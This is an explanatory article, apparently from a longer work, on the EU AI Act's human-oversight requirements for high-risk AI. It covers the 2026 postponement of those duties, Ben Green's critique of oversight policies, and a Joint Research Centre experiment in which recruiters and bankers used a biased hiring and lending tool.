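The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 names automation bias. But the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning were also overseeing a system, so the duty's effect depends largely on what exactly the law requires.

### Which tools the rule covers

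High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is uses listed in the Act, which according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The second is AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

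A program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, and one that marks spots on mammograms probably is too. A general chatbot that advises a shopkeeper on prices probably isn't. The Act covers only AI systems, so simple arithmetic like Robodebt's income averaging might fall outside it.

### What the maker must build in

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

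The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

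For example, a hiring program might score applicants from 0 to 100. Its provider might tell employers that the scores are less reliable for people who have taken career breaks, show which parts of an application lowered the score, and let the recruiter interview a low-scoring applicant anyway. The stop button matters less here than for a machine that acts by itself, because a recruiter can ignore the score.

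Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list. Training did not stop students in the flight simulator, or doctors using ChatGPT, from following wrong advice. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to be aware of the bias, and a provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual meets this requirement.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But the system flags people because they resemble someone on the list, so when one checker wrongly confirms a match, the other often will too.

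Two people checking separately may still do better than the pairs in the flight simulator, who shared one task and did no better than people flying alone. But the two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

### What the organisation using the tool must do

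The Act calls an organisation that uses a system its deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer would be unlikely to comply if it gave the job to an intern who isn't allowed to reject the hiring program's recommendations.

Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which would let an investigator see what the system recommended. When a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is in use. The Dutch parents didn't know that a program had selected their applications. Such a notice would have told them that a program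 was in use, but not which document was missing.

Both articles place these duties on organisations and none on the individual overseer. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on how many cases an overseer handles in a day.

### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both dates also apply to the deployer's duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

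Some systems will remain exempt from the rule even after these dates. A provider that sold even one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A provider with an old hiring program therefore has a reason not to change the design, even if a change would make the program easier to oversee.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The people who oversee high-risk systems still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

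For AI in products, the European Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14. It must first specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already give equal protection, and the limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. Machinery will have its own version of the requirements under a separate law.

The main reason for the delay was that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have such support in place "in due time" and sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in products. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14, based on the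 2024 version of the Act.

More time won't necessarily produce a clear test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective, when an overseer recognises automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. It is much easier to write a standard that requires a training course and an override button than one that requires people to use the button in the right cases.

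### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules like this can do harm even if everyone follows them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that most people can't do the oversight these policies require. Governments then answer critics by promising a human check, and so adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject.

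Suppose a city wants to buy a program that wrongly flags many honest benefit claims. Opponents object, and the city replies that an official will review every flag. The city buys the program, the official has a few minutes per case and no way to tell correct flags from wrong ones, and an honest family loses its income. The city and the vendor can then blame the official who approved the decision. Green mentions a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition program matched him to a suspect, and the police chief blamed poor detective work.

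People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County followed faulty scores less often than correct ones, and the commissioners in Dane County spared some defendants unnecessary cash bail. In both places, staff had information that their tool lacked, and neither result came from a rule requiring them to oversee it.

The Act addresses part of the objection. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't legally sell a badly tested program on the grounds that someone will oversee it. The deployer's duties should also make it harder to put all the blame on one official. Green's point about politics still applies, because a minister can defend a doubtful tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, whatever else the law requires.

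### Recruiters and bankers with a biased tool

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

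First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and decided how much of a profitable loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted how well each applicant would do. The "generic" version used details including gender and nationality, which the "fair" version left out.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had added up more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had paid back more. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so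 users could see that an applicant had lost points for being a woman.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but didn't follow either much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to the algorithm and no automation bias.

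People can evidently reject much of a tool's advice and still make decisions that reflect its bias. The generic AI pushed every choice between a man and a woman toward the man, and a small push was enough to reverse the professionals' preference for women. Counting how often people override a tool would not have revealed this effect.

Professionals who had said beforehand that they favoured a particular gender or nationality also chose accordingly, to about the same degree with either AI as with none. This eased the researchers' worry that people might use a fair AI to discriminate more precisely, but it also means that the fair AI didn't stop people from acting on their own prejudices.

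The experiment has an important limitation as a test of Article 14, because nobody gave the professionals the job of preventing discrimination and their pay depended only on how the applicants performed. An overseer with clear instructions might do better. But real recruiters face a similar conflict. In interviews after the experiment, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and wanted more guidance on when to override an AI.

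EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the experiment, calls for clear rules on overriding the AI, continuous monitoring of results, and data for decision makers on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test any of these measures. Monitoring is the easiest to defend, because only a comparison across many decisions could have shown that men were getting more of the jobs.

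### What the law leaves out

Oversight can work in some settings. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions people who took over when their self-driving car got into danger, child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice, and the many users who have spotted errors in ChatGPT's answers. In each example, people could check the output against something they could see or already knew. The ChatGPT example is the weakest because nobody counts the errors users didn't notice.

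But the paper mainly argues that oversight fails in many applications, and it calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. It reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. A defender of oversight could reasonably say that such failures are a reason to improve the conditions for oversight. The table compares the most important conditions with the two articles.

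| What the overseer needs | Do Articles 14 and 26 require it? |
|---|---|
| Authority to reject the output | Yes |
| Competence and training | Yes |
| Information about the tool's limits | Yes, as far as appropriate and proportionate |
| Separate information about the case | Not mentioned |
| Enough time for each case | Not mentioned, though "necessary support" may include it |
| A test of the person and the tool together before use | Not mentioned |

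The most serious omission may be separate information about the case. An overseer can fully understand a program's limits and still not know whether it is wrong about a particular applicant. Time also matters, because records don't help an overseer who has no time to open them. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells relied on their program somewhat more when they had only ten seconds.

A test would show whether the other conditions were good enough. Suppose a hiring program is wrong about 10 of every 100 applicants. A recruiter with full authority and training corrects 3 of those mistakes but overturns 6 of the 90 correct recommendations. Together they make 13 mistakes, compared with 10 for the program alone. The employer might never find this out unless courts or regulators interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring evidence.

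Testing whether an overseer catches a tool's mistakes gets harder as the tool improves. If the tool is wrong once in 100 cases, a test with 200 cases will contain about two mistakes, too few to estimate what share the overseer would catch. Testers can add more mistakes, but the overseer may then be more alert than at work. An organisation could instead mix cases with known answers into the overseer's normal work for several months.

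While the Act was still a proposal, ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or adds to it. Green wants to go further and require a government agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case through a democratic process. Article 26 requires a public authority to check that a high-risk system is in an EU database before using it, but not to show anyone that its staff can catch the system's mistakes.
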